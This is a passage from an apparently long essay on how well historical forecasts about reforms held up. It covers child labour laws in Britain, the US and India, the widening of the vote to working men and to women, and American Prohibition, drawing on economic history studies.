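Faster machinery is another possible explanation, and it probably accounts for much of the later growth in output. If owners would have bought the machines anyway, the industry might have grown even more with a longer day, but if they bought them because the day was shorter, the growth was partly a result of the law. Senior's forecast of ruin was wrong in either case, and he made it knowing that the machines were improving. He described several inventions he had seen on his tour and argued that costlier machinery would make long hours more necessary. It is still unclear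 whether the Act reduced profits somewhat below what they would have been without it.

Some writers say that Senior later admitted his error. In a mailing-list post, someone using the name Sandwichman traced this story to the historian Herman Freudenberger, who wrote that Senior recanted in 1863. Freudenberger had apparently taken the claim from a German book on the cotton trade. Sandwichman asked whether anybody knew where Senior had said so. Until somebody finds the statement, the recantation should not count as evidence.

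### Children in British mills

The British Acts regulated children's work without abolishing it, but many people have credited them with its decline. The factory inspectors' returns give this view mixed support. In a series compiled from them and reported by the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle, the share of cotton workers who were under thirteen fell from 13.4 per cent in 1835 to 4.7 per cent in 1838. This closely fits the timing of the 1833 Act, which inspectors started enforcing only after the 1835 count. But the share rose from 4.6 per cent in 1850 to 10.4 per cent in 1869, with the Acts still in force.

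In *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980), Clark Nardinelli concluded from the inspectors' figures for all textile factories that the law at most hastened a change already under way. Mills were moving from water power to steam, and steam mills employed fewer children. New self-acting spinning mules also needed less help. Fines were low and inspection was weak, so the law worked like a small tax on employing a child.

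In the returns for all textiles, the share of children halved in three years, from 15.9 to 7.9 per cent, a fall so fast that the switch from water to steam power can't easily explain it. Nardinelli cautiously estimated that in 1835 children made up about 14 per cent of the workers in steam mills and 21 per cent in water mills. On those figures, even if every water mill had switched to steam, the average would have fallen only to 14 per cent. He thought the real gap between the two kinds of mill was wider, but it would have to be far wider to explain a halving.

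Much of the fall in the number of working children under thirteen may never have happened. Few parents could prove a child's age, and a child who passed for thirteen could work full time, so the law gave families and employers a reason to overstate children's ages. Horner believed in 1837 that at least half the children with certificates saying they were thirteen were really twelve or younger. Each of these children would have dropped out of the count of under-thirteens while staying at work.

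New evidence from mill records also points to a smaller fall. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) traces half-timers from the school registers and age certificates of two large cotton firms, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, to the 1851 census. The census gave an occupation for only about two-thirds of them. Correcting the national cotton figures for this omission gives an estimate of 58,000 children under thirteen in textiles in 1851. The inspectors had counted 56,000 in 1835 and 33,000 in 1838. At the Strutt mills, children's share of the workforce rose from 17.9 per cent in 1838 to 22 per cent in 1841, then dropped to 11.5 per cent in 1844.

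The national figure is less certain than the record-matching behind it. The correction is based on two unusually large firms, which could afford to run schools and organize shifts of half-timers. Census entries such as "weaver" also do not show whether a child worked in a factory or at home, while the inspectors counted only children in factories. As a check, You and Tertzakian took the ratio of half-timers to men in Quarry Bank's wage books and applied it to all the men in cotton. This gave 34,000 children in cotton alone, against just under 30,000 by the first method. If they are right, the decline before 1850, whether caused by the law or by machinery, was much smaller than it had seemed.

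Counting child workers also misses the Acts' most direct effect, which was to shorten hours. A child working twelve hours a day before 1833 and a child working six and a half after 1844 each count as one worker, although the second worked little more than half as long. Tuttle notes that some scholars credit the laws with reducing hours, while others doubt that they deterred many employers.

The Acts could not have ended child labour, because most working children had jobs the Acts did not cover. In 1851, even after the correction, cotton employed only about a tenth of the working children aged eight to twelve in England and Wales, while farms employed more than a quarter. Some children moved from regulated work to worse jobs. Senior tells of a mill owner who also owned coal mines and found a small boy working in one of them. The boy said he was there "till I am old enough to go into factory".

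### State laws in America

American reformers saw child labour fall as they had wanted, but the laws may have had little to do with it. The share of children aged ten to thirteen with jobs fell from about 16 per cent in 1880 to about 3 per cent in 1930, and during that time nearly every state set a minimum age for factory work. The economic historian Robert Whaples cites research finding that children's share of industrial jobs had begun to shrink as early as 1840. Historians have also doubted that powerful employers would have let such laws pass while they still wanted child workers. If states banned child labour only after it stopped being profitable, the decline in child labour would have caused the laws.

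In *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, Moehling (1999) separated the effect of minimum-age laws from other changes by comparing children just below the age limit with those just above it. If a state sets the minimum age at fourteen, a thirteen-year-old cannot legally take a factory job but a fourteen-year-old can. Higher wages or better schools should affect both about equally, so an effective law should widen the gap in employment between them. Moehling compared this gap before and after states passed such laws, and also with the gap in states that had none. She concluded that the laws explained little or none of the national decline in child labour.

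By contrast, Russo and Feigenbaum's *Regulating Child Labor* (2020) found that the laws had large effects. It used complete census records for 1880 and for 1900 to 1930, whereas earlier researchers had used samples. The laws reduced work by boys and girls equally, mostly in cities, especially the largest. The effects were larger for the children of immigrants and for those whose parents worked in manufacturing and textiles. Another version of the paper, *The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*, reports limited effects on African American children.

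Finding no clear effect in a small sample does not show that there was none, because such a sample can easily miss an effect concentrated in a few groups. Suppose 6,000 thirteen-year-olds live in a state's cities, and a new law cuts the share who work from 15 to 10 per cent. A sample of one person in a hundred would include about 60 of these children, with nine working before the law and six after it. Chance alone could produce that difference. The complete census would show a fall from 900 to 600. Averaging city children with farm children, whom the laws mostly did not cover, hides the effect further.

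The extra records may not be the whole explanation, because the studies tested different things. Russo and Feigenbaum included compulsory schooling laws, which Moehling's comparison of factory ages was not designed to measure. Enforcement also improved during the period. Between 1910 and 1930, states that required parents to register births had fewer under-age workers than other states with child labour laws, presumably because inspectors could check a certificate. Horner had wanted something similar in 1837. *Child Labor and the Labor Supply of Other Household Members* (Manacorda, 2003) used differences between state laws to study how children's work affected their families in 1920, a method that makes sense only if the laws changed how many children worked.

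On balance, the newer result deserves more weight, because the effects appear in places that had factories and inspectors, and are weak where the laws barely applied. This pattern supports the reformers' claim that a law could take children out of factories, but gives much less support to any hope that it could take them out of the fields.

### India's 1986 ban

In 1986 India banned the employment of children under fourteen in certain occupations. Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li (2020), in *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation*, used employment surveys from before and after the ban and found that child employment rose among the children it affected more, relative to those it affected less. Children's wages also fell relative to adults'. This is a real case of what Hirschman called perversity.

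Bharadwaj and colleagues explain this with a model in which families send children to work because the parents alone cannot earn enough to live on. An employer who might be fined for hiring a child will offer the child less. Suppose a family needs 100 rupees a day, the parents earn 80 and one child earns the other 20. If the ban lowers the child's wage to 12 rupees, the family is 8 rupees short and may send a second child to work. A richer family would be more likely to keep the first child at home if the wage fell.

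The study's main comparison is therefore between children of the same age whose siblings were young enough to fall under the ban and those whose siblings could still work legally. If the explanation is right, children whose siblings were banned from working should have gone to work more often after 1986, because their families had lost income. This is a better test than comparing children above and below fourteen, who differ in many other ways.

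The result applies to a ban that was weak enough for employers to go on hiring children at lower wages, in a country where many families were close to subsistence. If inspectors had been able to eliminate the jobs altogether, families would have lost the child's whole wage and been unable to replace it with a sibling's. The rise was measured relative to less affected children, so it does not show that child labour increased in India as a whole. In a VoxEU article, *Why do bans increase child labour*, the three economists said that their findings were not an argument against every government policy on child labour, and suggested paying cash to poor families and spending more on education.

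## Extending the vote to working men and to women

Few mill workers could vote for the Parliaments that passed the Factory Acts. In 1852 about a fifth of Britain's adult men could vote, and no women could. Parliament gave the vote to many working men in the towns in 1867 and in the countryside in 1884. Some American states let women vote from the late nineteenth century, and a constitutional amendment extended this to the whole country in 1920. Supporters and opponents mostly expected quick and drastic results, because they assumed that the new voters would all want the same thing. But the British poor did not plunder the rich, and large-scale redistribution took forty years or more. American women did not vote as a bloc, although giving them the vote seems to have increased public spending and reduced child deaths.

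### Plunder or working-class rule

The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay had helped to win the vote for much of the middle class in 1832, but he dreaded extending it further. In May 1857 he wrote to Thomas Jefferson's biographer, Henry Randall, that purely democratic institutions must sooner or later "destroy liberty, or civilization, or both" (American Heritage has printed the letter as *A Letter From Lord Macaulay*). He thought this would happen almost at once in crowded Europe, where either the poor would plunder the rich or a military government would stop them and end liberty. America would be safe while its poor could still find empty land, but he expected its turn to come in the twentieth century. Hungry voters in New York State would then prefer a demagogue to a statesman who preached patience, and plunder would deepen the slump that had caused it.

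Robert Lowe, a Liberal MP, read part of this letter to the Commons in 1866. His own party's government had proposed to lower the property qualification for voting in towns from a house worth £10 a year to one worth £7. Together with changes in the counties, this would have added about 400,000 voters to the existing 900,000. In his speech of 13 March, according to Hansard, Lowe predicted that elections would at first become more corrupt and that the Conservatives would gain seats, because many of the new voters shared their opinions. Later, he thought, the working men would notice that they were a majority and use their trade unions to organize for themselves.

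Lowe went further on 26 April, in a speech also recorded in Hansard. He predicted that one franchise bill would lead to another until the qualification was "so low that it will keep out nobody". He said a democratic House of Commons would tax imports, go to war more readily, and sweep away the House of Lords, the established Church and the independence of judges. He admitted that he could not prove how many seats the workers would control, and blamed the government for withholding its plans for the constituencies. He drew his other evidence from France, the United States and the British colonies, where more men could vote.

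The bill failed, but the next year a Conservative government passed a more generous one. Thomas Carlyle responded in August 1867 with *Shooting Niagara*, an essay comparing the reform to going over the falls. He predicted that democracy would run its full course "towards the Bottomless", that Christianity would disappear within about fifty years, and that free trade would have no limits.

Karl Marx hoped for the outcome these men feared. In *The Chartists*, an article of August 1852 for an American newspaper, he wrote that universal suffrage in England would inevitably bring "the political supremacy of the working class". He reasoned that workers were a majority there and knew they were a class, and that the countryside had no peasants to outvote them. His evidence included that summer's election in Halifax, where custom allowed everyone present to choose candidates by a show of hands before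 the electors voted. By his account, a crowd of 20,000 chose Ernest Jones, a leader of the Chartist campaign for universal male suffrage, but about 500 voters then gave the seats to other men.

Supporters in Parliament were more cautious. One told the Commons that workers would accept the 1866 bill as a fair settlement "for many years to come", according to Hansard. Lowe reported that John Stuart Mill, by then an MP, had predicted a school in every parish within a few years if working men sat in the Commons. Lowe disputed this, saying the working classes had never shown any interest in the subject.

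Macaulay and Marx used the same simple reasoning, which economists later turned into a formal model. In an invented example, seven men earn 10, 15, 20, 25, 60, 70 and 150 shillings a week, an average of 50. A candidate proposes a 10 per cent tax on every income, with the proceeds shared equally. The tax raises 35 shillings, so each man gets back five. Anyone who earns less than the average gains, and the man with the middle income among the voters decides the election.

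| Who can vote | Middle voter's income | Tax he pays | Money he gets back | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three richest | 70s | 7s | 5s | Against |
| The five richest | 60s | 6s | 5s | Against |
| All seven | 25s | 2s 6d | 5s | For |

Macaulay and Marx had in mind the case in the last row. The model also assumes that voters care only about this tax and that Parliament does what the middle voter wants, and neither assumption fitted Victorian Britain well.

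### What happened after 1867

The 1867 Act gave the vote to male householders in the towns, however cheap their houses, and almost doubled the British electorate to about 2.5 million. The 1884 Act applied the same rule to the countryside. More than five million men, about six in ten, could then vote.

The Liberals won the first election under the new rules, in 1868, although Lowe had expected the Conservatives to gain. Ernest Jones stood in Manchester, where working householders could now vote, and lost again. The Conservatives won in 1874 and governed for most of the two decades after 1886. Two miners entered the Commons in 1874, but they sat with the Liberals. Labour first formed a government in 1924 and first won a majority in 1945.

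Taxes on the rich fell at first. Lowe became Chancellor of the Exchequer in 1868 and cut the income tax from sixpence in the pound to threepence over five years. Gladstone fought the 1874 election on a promise to abolish it. He lost, and Disraeli's government cut it to twopence. Parliament brought in steeply graduated death duties only in 1894, old-age pensions in 1908 and an extra income tax on the very rich after the budget of 1909.

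The economic historian Peter Lindert estimated in *Growing Public* (2004) that British social spending, mainly on relief for the poor, was less than 1 per cent of national income in 1880 and about 1.4 per cent in 1910. Poor relief had taken a larger share in the 1820s, before the first Reform Act. For a generation, a prediction made in 1867 that nothing would change would have been more accurate than Macaulay's or Marx's.

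Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson see more redistribution in this record. Their paper *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) argues that Britain's rulers widened the vote to prevent revolution. A government facing riots can promise to help the poor, but the poor know it may break the promise once the riots end. Giving them the vote makes the promise harder to break. Acemoglu and Robinson note that taxes later rose, and cite estimates that income inequality peaked around 1870 and then fell sharply by 1901. The economic historian Charles Feinstein had already disputed those estimates, and thought inequality changed much less. Even a sharp fall would not be strong evidence that the wider vote reduced inequality, because cheap American grain was making British workers better off in the same years. In later work covering many countries, Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues found that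 democracy raised tax revenue but had no reliable effect on inequality.

### Why redistribution was slow

The delay arose partly because Britain was nearer to the second row of the table than to the third. The 1884 Act still left out about four men in ten, including those on poor relief and many who had recently moved house. Toke Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta found a similar pattern in local government in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise in England and Wales* (2010). As towns widened the local vote, spending on amenities such as sewers and water fell at first, and rose only when poorer people could vote too. The early new voters were small property holders who resented paying local taxes. But in Victorian Britain far fewer than three men in seven earned more than the average, so the limits of the franchise cannot explain the whole delay.

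Working men also disagreed with one another about religion, drink, Ireland and the empire, and many of them distrusted the state. Some of what they agreed on cost taxpayers almost nothing, such as the legal protection for union funds and the right to picket peacefully that Parliament granted in the 1870s. MPs received no salary until 1911, so a working man needed a union or a patron to support him in Parliament. Until the same year, the House of Lords could block any law. War did more than votes to bring about large taxes on the rich. The top rate of British income tax rose from about 8 per cent in 1914 to more than 50 per cent in 1918. *Taxing the Rich* (2016), by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, found that top rates jumped similarly in other countries that raised mass armies, while wider suffrage alone had little effect on them.

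### Scoring the forecasts about working men

Lowe's two best predictions were that Parliament would keep widening the vote and that trade unions would become a political machine. Parliament widened the vote in 1884, 1918 and 1928, until almost every adult could vote, and in 1885 it divided most of the country into constituencies of more equal size. The unions helped to found what became the Labour Party in 1900. Lowe was right about where the process led, though it took sixty years.

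Lowe was mostly wrong about institutions. The House of Lords lost its veto but still exists, the Church of England is still established, and judges are not elected. Corruption fell after Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872 and limited candidates' spending in 1883. Lowe could reply that these laws dealt with the danger he had warned of, and that excuse has some force here because the changes Parliament made are on record.

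Lowe and Carlyle both opposed the reform, but Lowe expected it to lead to tariffs and Carlyle expected free trade. Carlyle was right for nearly fifty years, and in 1906 voters overwhelmingly rejected a party campaigning for tariffs. Lowe had reasoned from Canada, Victoria and the United States, where workers could hope that a tariff would protect their jobs from British factories. He overlooked an important difference, which was that British workers ate imported food and a tariff would have raised the price of bread. Carlyle was much less accurate about religion, since Christianity was still very much alive in Britain in 1917.

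Macaulay and Marx had forecast what would happen under full democracy, which the Acts of 1867 and 1884 did not create, so the fair test for Britain begins in 1918, when nearly all men and most women over thirty got the vote. Parties that opposed socialism governed for most of the next 25 years. In the United States, the depression of the 1930s closely resembled Macaulay's hungry winter. New Yorkers helped elect their governor, Franklin Roosevelt, as president. He raised taxes on the rich and paid relief to the unemployed, but neither liberty nor civilization perished. Germany did lose its liberty in 1933, during a slump and with universal suffrage, so the danger Macaulay described was real, but he was wrong to call it certain.

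Mill was right about the schools, but wrong that Parliament would need working-class members to vote for them. In 1870 the first Parliament elected under the new rules passed an Act to provide elementary schools wherever they were lacking, though that Parliament had no working-class members.

### A bloc of women, or a second vote for husbands

Forecasters also treated women as if they all thought alike. American opponents of women's suffrage said that politics would divide families and that mothers would neglect their children, which is Hirschman's jeopardy argument applied to the home. They said women knew too little about public affairs to vote well. The National Association Opposed to Woman Suffrage gave out a leaflet claiming that most women eligible to vote were married and could only "double or annul" their husbands' votes. The idea that wives would double their husbands' votes is hard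 to reconcile with the warning about divided families, because couples who vote alike have little reason to quarrel over politics.

Suffragists promised that women would look after cities as they looked after homes. In a 1910 book, the journalist Rheta Childe Dorr wrote that a city governed by men and women together would have no slums or sweatshops, and "no babies dying because of an impure milk supply". The economist Grant Miller quotes this passage in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), where he tests the suffragists' promise. The South African novelist Olive Schreiner predicted in *Woman and Labour* (1911) that women's share in government would herald the end of war. Others expected women to clean up corrupt politics, and some hoped they would vote to close saloons.

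Emma Goldman, an anarchist who wanted equality for women, thought all this was nonsense. In her 1910 essay *Woman Suffrage*, she used better evidence than most people on either side, pointing to the western states where women already voted and saying that politics there was no purer.

Politicians and journalists also expected women to vote as a bloc. In 1920 the national press predicted in headlines that women would decide the next presidential election (Peters 2020, reviewing a book on women voters).

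### Counting women's votes

Women's first votes are hard to study because ballots do not show who cast them. The National Women's History Museum's *Women's Political Participation After 1920* notes that only Illinois recorded the presidential vote by sex, and reliable opinion polls did not yet exist. In *Counting Women's Ballots* (2016), Kevin Corder and Christina Wolbrecht estimated women's turnout from census figures and the total votes cast in small areas.

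In an invented example, one county has 1,000 men and 1,000 women of voting age, and 1,000 people vote. That total alone gives almost no information about which sex voted more. A second county has 1,200 men and 800 women, and 1,060 people vote. If each sex votes at the same rate in both counties, turnout must be 65 per cent for men and 35 per cent for women. Real counties differ in other ways, so Corder and Wolbrecht used many areas and a method that lets turnout vary between them. Their figures are still estimates that depend on assumptions about how much turnout varies.

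Smithsonian Magazine reports estimates that about a third of women and two-thirds of men voted in 1920. Women's turnout varied widely between states. More than half of women voted in Kansas and Missouri, where the parties were competitive, but only about 6 per cent did in Virginia, which had a poll tax and one dominant party. If lack of interest or knowledge had been the main obstacle, the gap between states should have been smaller.

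Women's votes gave no party a decisive advantage. Corder and Wolbrecht found that women's choices varied by place and time, and often added to the lead of whichever party was already ahead. Southern women were divided, according to Morgan-Collins's *Votes For and By Women*. The Republicans made gains across the South in 1920, but hardly any in counties with large black populations, where white women had a reason to defend white supremacy. More men and women voted in 1928, when national turnout rose from 44 to 52 per cent, according to *Female Voters and the Rum and Religion Election of 1928*, a chapter of Corder and Wolbrecht's book. Women's turnout took decades to catch up with men's, and has exceeded it in every presidential election since 1980.

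The leaflet's "double or annul" was therefore a fairly good forecast of election results. It was a poor forecast of what governments would do.

### Estimating what the vote changed

Twenty-nine states let women vote before the amendment forced the rest to do so, and researchers can use the different dates to estimate the effect on state spending. Suppose that one state gave women the vote in 1912 and its neighbour waited until 1920. Between 1910 and 1918 the first state's yearly spending rose from $50 to $70 a head, and the neighbour's from $40 to $54. If the first state's spending would also have risen by $14 without the reform, the reform accounts for the other $6 of its $20 rise. Researchers can partly check this assumption by seeing whether spending in the two states moved together before 1912, and can then look for a similar change in the second state after 1920.

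Lott and Kenny (1999), in *Did Women's Suffrage Change the Size and Scope of Government?*, compared all 48 states from 1870 to 1940. They estimated that in a typical state, suffrage raised the share of adults who voted by about 18 percentage points immediately and by 33 points after 45 years. They also estimated that the extra turnout raised state spending by 14 per cent immediately, 21 per cent after 25 years and 28 per cent after 45 years.

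These are large effects, but most of the growth in government had other causes. State spending per head, adjusted for inflation, rose by 88 per cent between 1913 and 1922, and Lott and Kenny attributed about a sixth of that rise to women's votes. State governments accounted for only about a tenth of all American government spending at the time.

Child deaths provide more persuasive evidence. Miller found that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent after women gained the vote, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide. Local spending on public health rose suddenly, and paid for workers who went door to door teaching families to boil milk and wash their hands. Miller found declines only in deaths from infectious childhood diseases that hygiene could prevent, such as diphtheria and diarrhoeal disease, whereas a general rise in prosperity would probably have reduced other deaths too. Opponents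 had wrongly predicted that children would suffer. Suffragists correctly predicted an improvement but greatly exaggerated its size, since women's votes explain nearly 10 per cent of the fall in child mortality between 1900 and 1930.

Policy changed a great deal even though women voted much like men, perhaps because parties competed for their votes. A party that fears losing women's votes may promise a clinic, and its rival will then promise one too, so women get the clinic and the parties' vote shares stay the same. Congress seems to have behaved like this in 1921, before anyone knew how women would vote, when it approved more than a million dollars a year for the health of mothers and babies under the Sheppard-Towner Act. Miller quotes a historian who thought that the main force moving Congress was "fear of being punished at the polls". The mistaken forecast that women would vote as a bloc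 thus helped to bring about some of the policies the bloc was expected to demand.

The fear faded when no bloc appeared, and Congress let the programme lapse in 1929. Morgan-Collins (2018) notes that politicians later reversed some of the early gains.

### Doubts about the estimates

States did not adopt women's suffrage at random times. The early adopters were nearly all in the West, and whatever led a state to give women the vote might also have led it to spend more on children. Arnsbarger (2023) studies whether women's growing employment helped bring about suffrage, by comparing votes in the House of Representatives in 1915 and 1919. Women's wages could also have affected children's health.

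Lott and Kenny answered this objection by looking at the states that had suffrage imposed on them, where local enthusiasm cannot explain the timing. They found similar effects there, and so did Miller. This answer is good but incomplete, because those states all changed in the same year, soon after a world war, and many were in the South. Miller also found that child mortality did not start to fall unusually fast just before suffrage, as it might have if something earlier had caused the decline.

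Economists have since noticed another problem with comparing states that adopt a law at different dates. Suppose suffrage raises spending by $5 a head in its first decade and by another $5 in its second, and nothing else changes. If one state adopts it in 1910 and another in 1920, spending rises by $5 in both during the 1920s, so comparing them would make it seem that suffrage had no effect in the later adopter. Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 how standard methods mix such misleading comparisons with sound ones. Here the flaw would make the estimates too low. Lott and Kenny's main method partly avoids it by allowing the effect to grow with turnout.

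Lott and Kenny found that total spending rose, but they found no clear rise in spending on schools, social services or roads, the only categories they could follow through the whole period. These made up just 41 per cent of spending, so the extra money may have gone elsewhere, but the finding counts against explaining the increase by what women wanted. When Lott and Kenny left out road spending and the years with extreme changes, the estimated effect shrank by about an eighth and was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Miller's finding deserves more confidence because it connects the vote to particular spending and to deaths that this spending could have prevented.

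### Switzerland

Swiss men rejected national voting rights for women in a 1959 referendum and approved them in another in 1971. Because the change came so late, researchers can study its effects without having to separate them from those of recovery from a recent war or the first use of germ theory. Abrams and Settle (1999) estimated that women's suffrage raised Swiss spending on social welfare by 28 per cent and made the government larger overall.

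The match with Lott and Kenny's 28 per cent is a coincidence, since theirs was for all state spending after 45 years. The Swiss study also relies more on guesswork about what would have happened if women had not gained the vote. It treats women's suffrage as a single nationwide change in 1971, so no part of Switzerland serves as a comparison, and many rich countries were expanding pensions and welfare in the 1970s. The study supports the American finding on the direction of the effect but is weaker evidence of its size. Switzerland stayed out of both world wars while only men could vote, so women's votes were not necessary for peace.

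### Mistaken forecasts and missed effects

Some forecasts correctly identified what suffrage might affect but were wrong about the effect. Opponents expected suffrage to break up homes, but the American divorce rate was about 1.6 per thousand people in both 1920 and 1930. Other changes could have hidden a small effect, but there was no wave of broken marriages. Schreiner's hope for the end of war failed within thirty years, though she may have been partly right. *It's Susan B. Anthony Day. Here's how women's suffrage changed the world* argues that the spread of women's suffrage transformed international relations. Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues found in *The Suffragist Peace* (2020) that democracies became less likely to start conflicts once women could vote. This evidence is weaker than Miller's because so many other things changed as suffrage spread.

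Other effects did not come up in the debate. Lowe and Marx argued about whether poor voters would tax the rich, but neither foresaw that conscript armies would do more than the ballot to raise those taxes. *Municipal Housekeeping* (Carruthers and Wanamaker, 2015) attributed up to a third of the rise in public school spending in the American South between 1920 and 1940 to women's votes. Most black southerners still could not vote, so white schools gained far more than black ones, and the gap between them widened. Some white southern suffragists had openly promised that women's votes would strengthen white supremacy, but those who made the familiar forecasts about mothers and children did not consider whose children would benefit. Black children may still have gained something, since Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) found that children from disadvantaged families, both black and white, stayed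 in school longer if they grew up after women could vote.

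## Prohibition in the United States

The abolition of slavery, the Factory Acts and votes for women all lasted, which makes them a misleading sample of reforms. People remember the reforms they still live under and tend to forget abandoned ones, along with the warnings against them. This makes opponents look less accurate than they were, even if nobody collects famous wrong quotations. Suppose legislatures pass 100 reforms and opponents correctly predict that 40 will fail. If legislatures repeal 30 of those failures and people remember only the 70 surviving reforms, opponents will seem to have been right about only 10 of the 70.

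American Prohibition, a national ban on the alcohol trade from 1920 to 1933, is the best-known exception. The historian Jack Blocker notes in *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, Skeptic's reprint of his 2006 article, that the Eighteenth Amendment is the only amendment to the US Constitution ever repealed. Prohibition's supporters were right that it would reduce drinking, but they greatly exaggerated how much, and they never established the economic gains they claimed. Its opponents were right about evasion and lost taxes, though repeal did not prove them right about everything else.

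### What the ban covered

The Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling, transporting, importing and exporting "intoxicating liquors" as drinks, but not drinking them. Congress approved it in 1917, and enough states had ratified it by January 1919. Congress then passed the Volstead Act, which counted any drink with at least 0.5 per cent alcohol as intoxicating. This stunned the brewers, who had expected beer of moderate strength to stay legal. People who made forecasts in 1917 therefore could not have known how strict the law would be.

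People could still keep liquor at home for themselves and their guests. Doctors could prescribe it, and churches could use wine. Growers could sell grape concentrate, which buyers diluted and fermented. Blocker thinks many supporters of the ban were drinkers who wanted to close the saloons without giving up alcohol themselves.

### What supporters promised

*The Debate over the Eighteenth Amendment* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington) reprints speeches from 1917. Senator Beckham of Kentucky said that alcohol produced more pauperism, crime and sorrow than all other causes combined, and that Americans wasted nearly $2.5 billion a year on it. Senator Kenyon of Iowa promised that "a saloonless Nation means an efficient Nation". The Anti-Saloon League, the main campaign group, expected habitual drinkers to die off while a new generation grew up abstinent. Some hopes were utopian, including a promise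 that hell itself would be for rent (Levine and Reinarman, 1991, *From Prohibition to Regulation*).

Senator Shafroth of Colorado compared states that had already banned alcohol with states that licensed saloons. The dry states had 46 paupers per 100,000 people, while the licensing states had 127. The dry states also had fewer than half as many people recorded as insane, and their manufacturing output had grown faster. But the dry states were mostly rural. States with large cities had more almshouses and asylums where officials could count people, and a state with few factories can easily have a high percentage growth in manufacturing. Shafroth's comparison could not separate the effect of the ban from these differences.

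### Irving Fisher's six billion dollars

The most ambitious forecast of economic gains came from Irving Fisher of Yale, one of the leading economists of his time. He started from laboratory tests of people who had been drinking. According to Daniel Okrent's history *Last Call*, quoted in Econlib (2014), Fisher determined that a single drink reduced efficiency by 2 per cent, and translated this into more than a billion dollars of national output. For illustration, if workers who together produce $50 billion a year each had one drink before work, a 2 per cent loss would be $1 billion. The estimate depends on how many workers drink, how much and when, and on whether a lower score in a laboratory means an equal drop in work done in a factory.

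Fisher (1928), in *Prohibition Still at Its Worst*, put the gain from greater efficiency at $3 billion a year. He added another $3 billion for spending that had shifted from drink to the products of other industries. The total was about 6 per cent of national output, and he thought it could hardly be less.

The economist Herman Feldman and the industrialist Pierre du Pont objected that laboratory tests could not support an estimate in dollars. Most experimenters had given people alcohol some time before the task, in one case eleven hours before, and not while they were working. Fisher called this a fairer criticism than most. He said he would rely less on the tests than on what employers told him, but he kept his $3 billion estimate, arguing that he had allowed a margin for error. Employers could report that sober men worked better, but he could not calculate the country's gain in dollars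 from such reports.

The case for the second $3 billion was even weaker. If a man buys shoes instead of beer, the country makes more shoes and less beer, and total output need not rise. The whole sum is a gain only if the beer was worth nothing to him. Fisher discounted what drinkers wanted because, according to Curott and Snow (2023) in *Nudging to Prohibition?*, he believed that ignorance, limited reasoning and weak willpower kept people from choosing sensibly about alcohol. They regard him as a pioneer of behavioural economics. Even if he was right, only part of the money would be a gain. Many people also kept buying drink, at several times the earlier price.

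A letter in Press' *The Finance of Prohibition* (1927) quotes Fisher as saying he had not found an economist willing to call Prohibition economically harmful. In *The Stock Market Crash – and After* (1930) he wrote that it had probably helped to raise the national income and share prices. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that Prohibition brought no measurable gain in productivity. There may still have been a gain, because an increase of 2 or 3 per cent would be hard to detect in a decade when factories were also installing electric motors and assembly lines. But Fisher had no evidence to justify his figure.

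### Spies, smugglers and lost taxes

Opponents in Congress focused mainly on enforcement. Senator Penrose of Pennsylvania said enforcing the ban would take an army. Representative Gard of Ohio and a colleague expected "a vast number of liquor spies", searches of private homes and great expense. Senator Warren Harding, who later had to enforce the ban as president, said no law could be stronger than the public sentiment behind it. Senator Weeks of Massachusetts warned that the government would struggle to replace the lost tax revenue, and that the ban would set back "real temperance".

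Shafroth said that state bans had failed because liquor came in from neighbouring states where it was legal. He argued that a national ban would stop this, and that people would obey it because they feared the federal courts.

Shafroth was right that the law could destroy the legal industry. According to Blocker, the country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. But smugglers and small illegal producers replaced part of the supply, and prosecutions clogged the courts. The Anti-Saloon League had expected state police to do most of the enforcement, so it did not insist on enough money for federal enforcement. Many states then did little to enforce the law. In 1926 Senator Bruce of Maryland told a committee that the ban had hardly "gone into practical effect at all" (U.S. Senate, *The National Prohibition Law*). That was too strong, as the figures on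 drinking show, but the opponents had forecast evasion much better than Shafroth had.

They were also right that Prohibition would reduce tax revenue. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) reports that alcohol provided 35 per cent of federal revenue in 1914. Between 1919 and 1929, federal revenue from spirits fell from $365 million to less than $13 million, and revenue from beer from $117 million to almost nothing. The new income tax made the loss bearable while incomes were high.

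### Estimating illegal drinking

Bootleggers did not report their sales, so researchers have to infer how much people drank from the effects, such as deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes. They measure how such an effect rose and fell with drinking in years when tax records show consumption, then use that relationship to estimate consumption during Prohibition. Suppose a country has 14 cirrhosis deaths a year per 100,000 people when people drink 2 gallons of pure alcohol each, and 11 when they drink 1.5 gallons. Each half gallon goes with three deaths, so if the death rate falls to 8 under a ban, people are probably drinking about 1 gallon.

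All the available measures can mislead. Cirrhosis usually takes years to develop, so it responds slowly when people start drinking more. Bad liquor can kill more people without anyone drinking more of it. Arrests for drunkenness depend on the share of drunk people the police arrest. Fisher first assumed that this share was 40 per cent before Prohibition and 90 per cent from 1923, but changed these figures to 55 and 70 per cent after a survey of police chiefs. If the number of arrests had stayed the same, the first pair would mean that drunkenness had fallen by 56 per cent, and the second by only 21 per cent.

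The choice of starting year can reverse the result. Drinking was unusually low by 1919 because of wartime restrictions and because millions of young men had been in the army. A San Francisco hop grower named Horst measured from that year and blamed Prohibition for the increase that followed. Fisher's allies measured from before the war and found an improvement, but this credited Prohibition with some of the war's effects. Fisher could also be careless about causes. According to Okrent, he counted a 20 per cent fall in New York arrests for foul language as evidence for the ban, though people may just have been getting used to swearing. In *Prohibition and Statistics*, Rice (1924) had already complained that people condone "the most flagrant statistical errors" when they think a cause is righteous.

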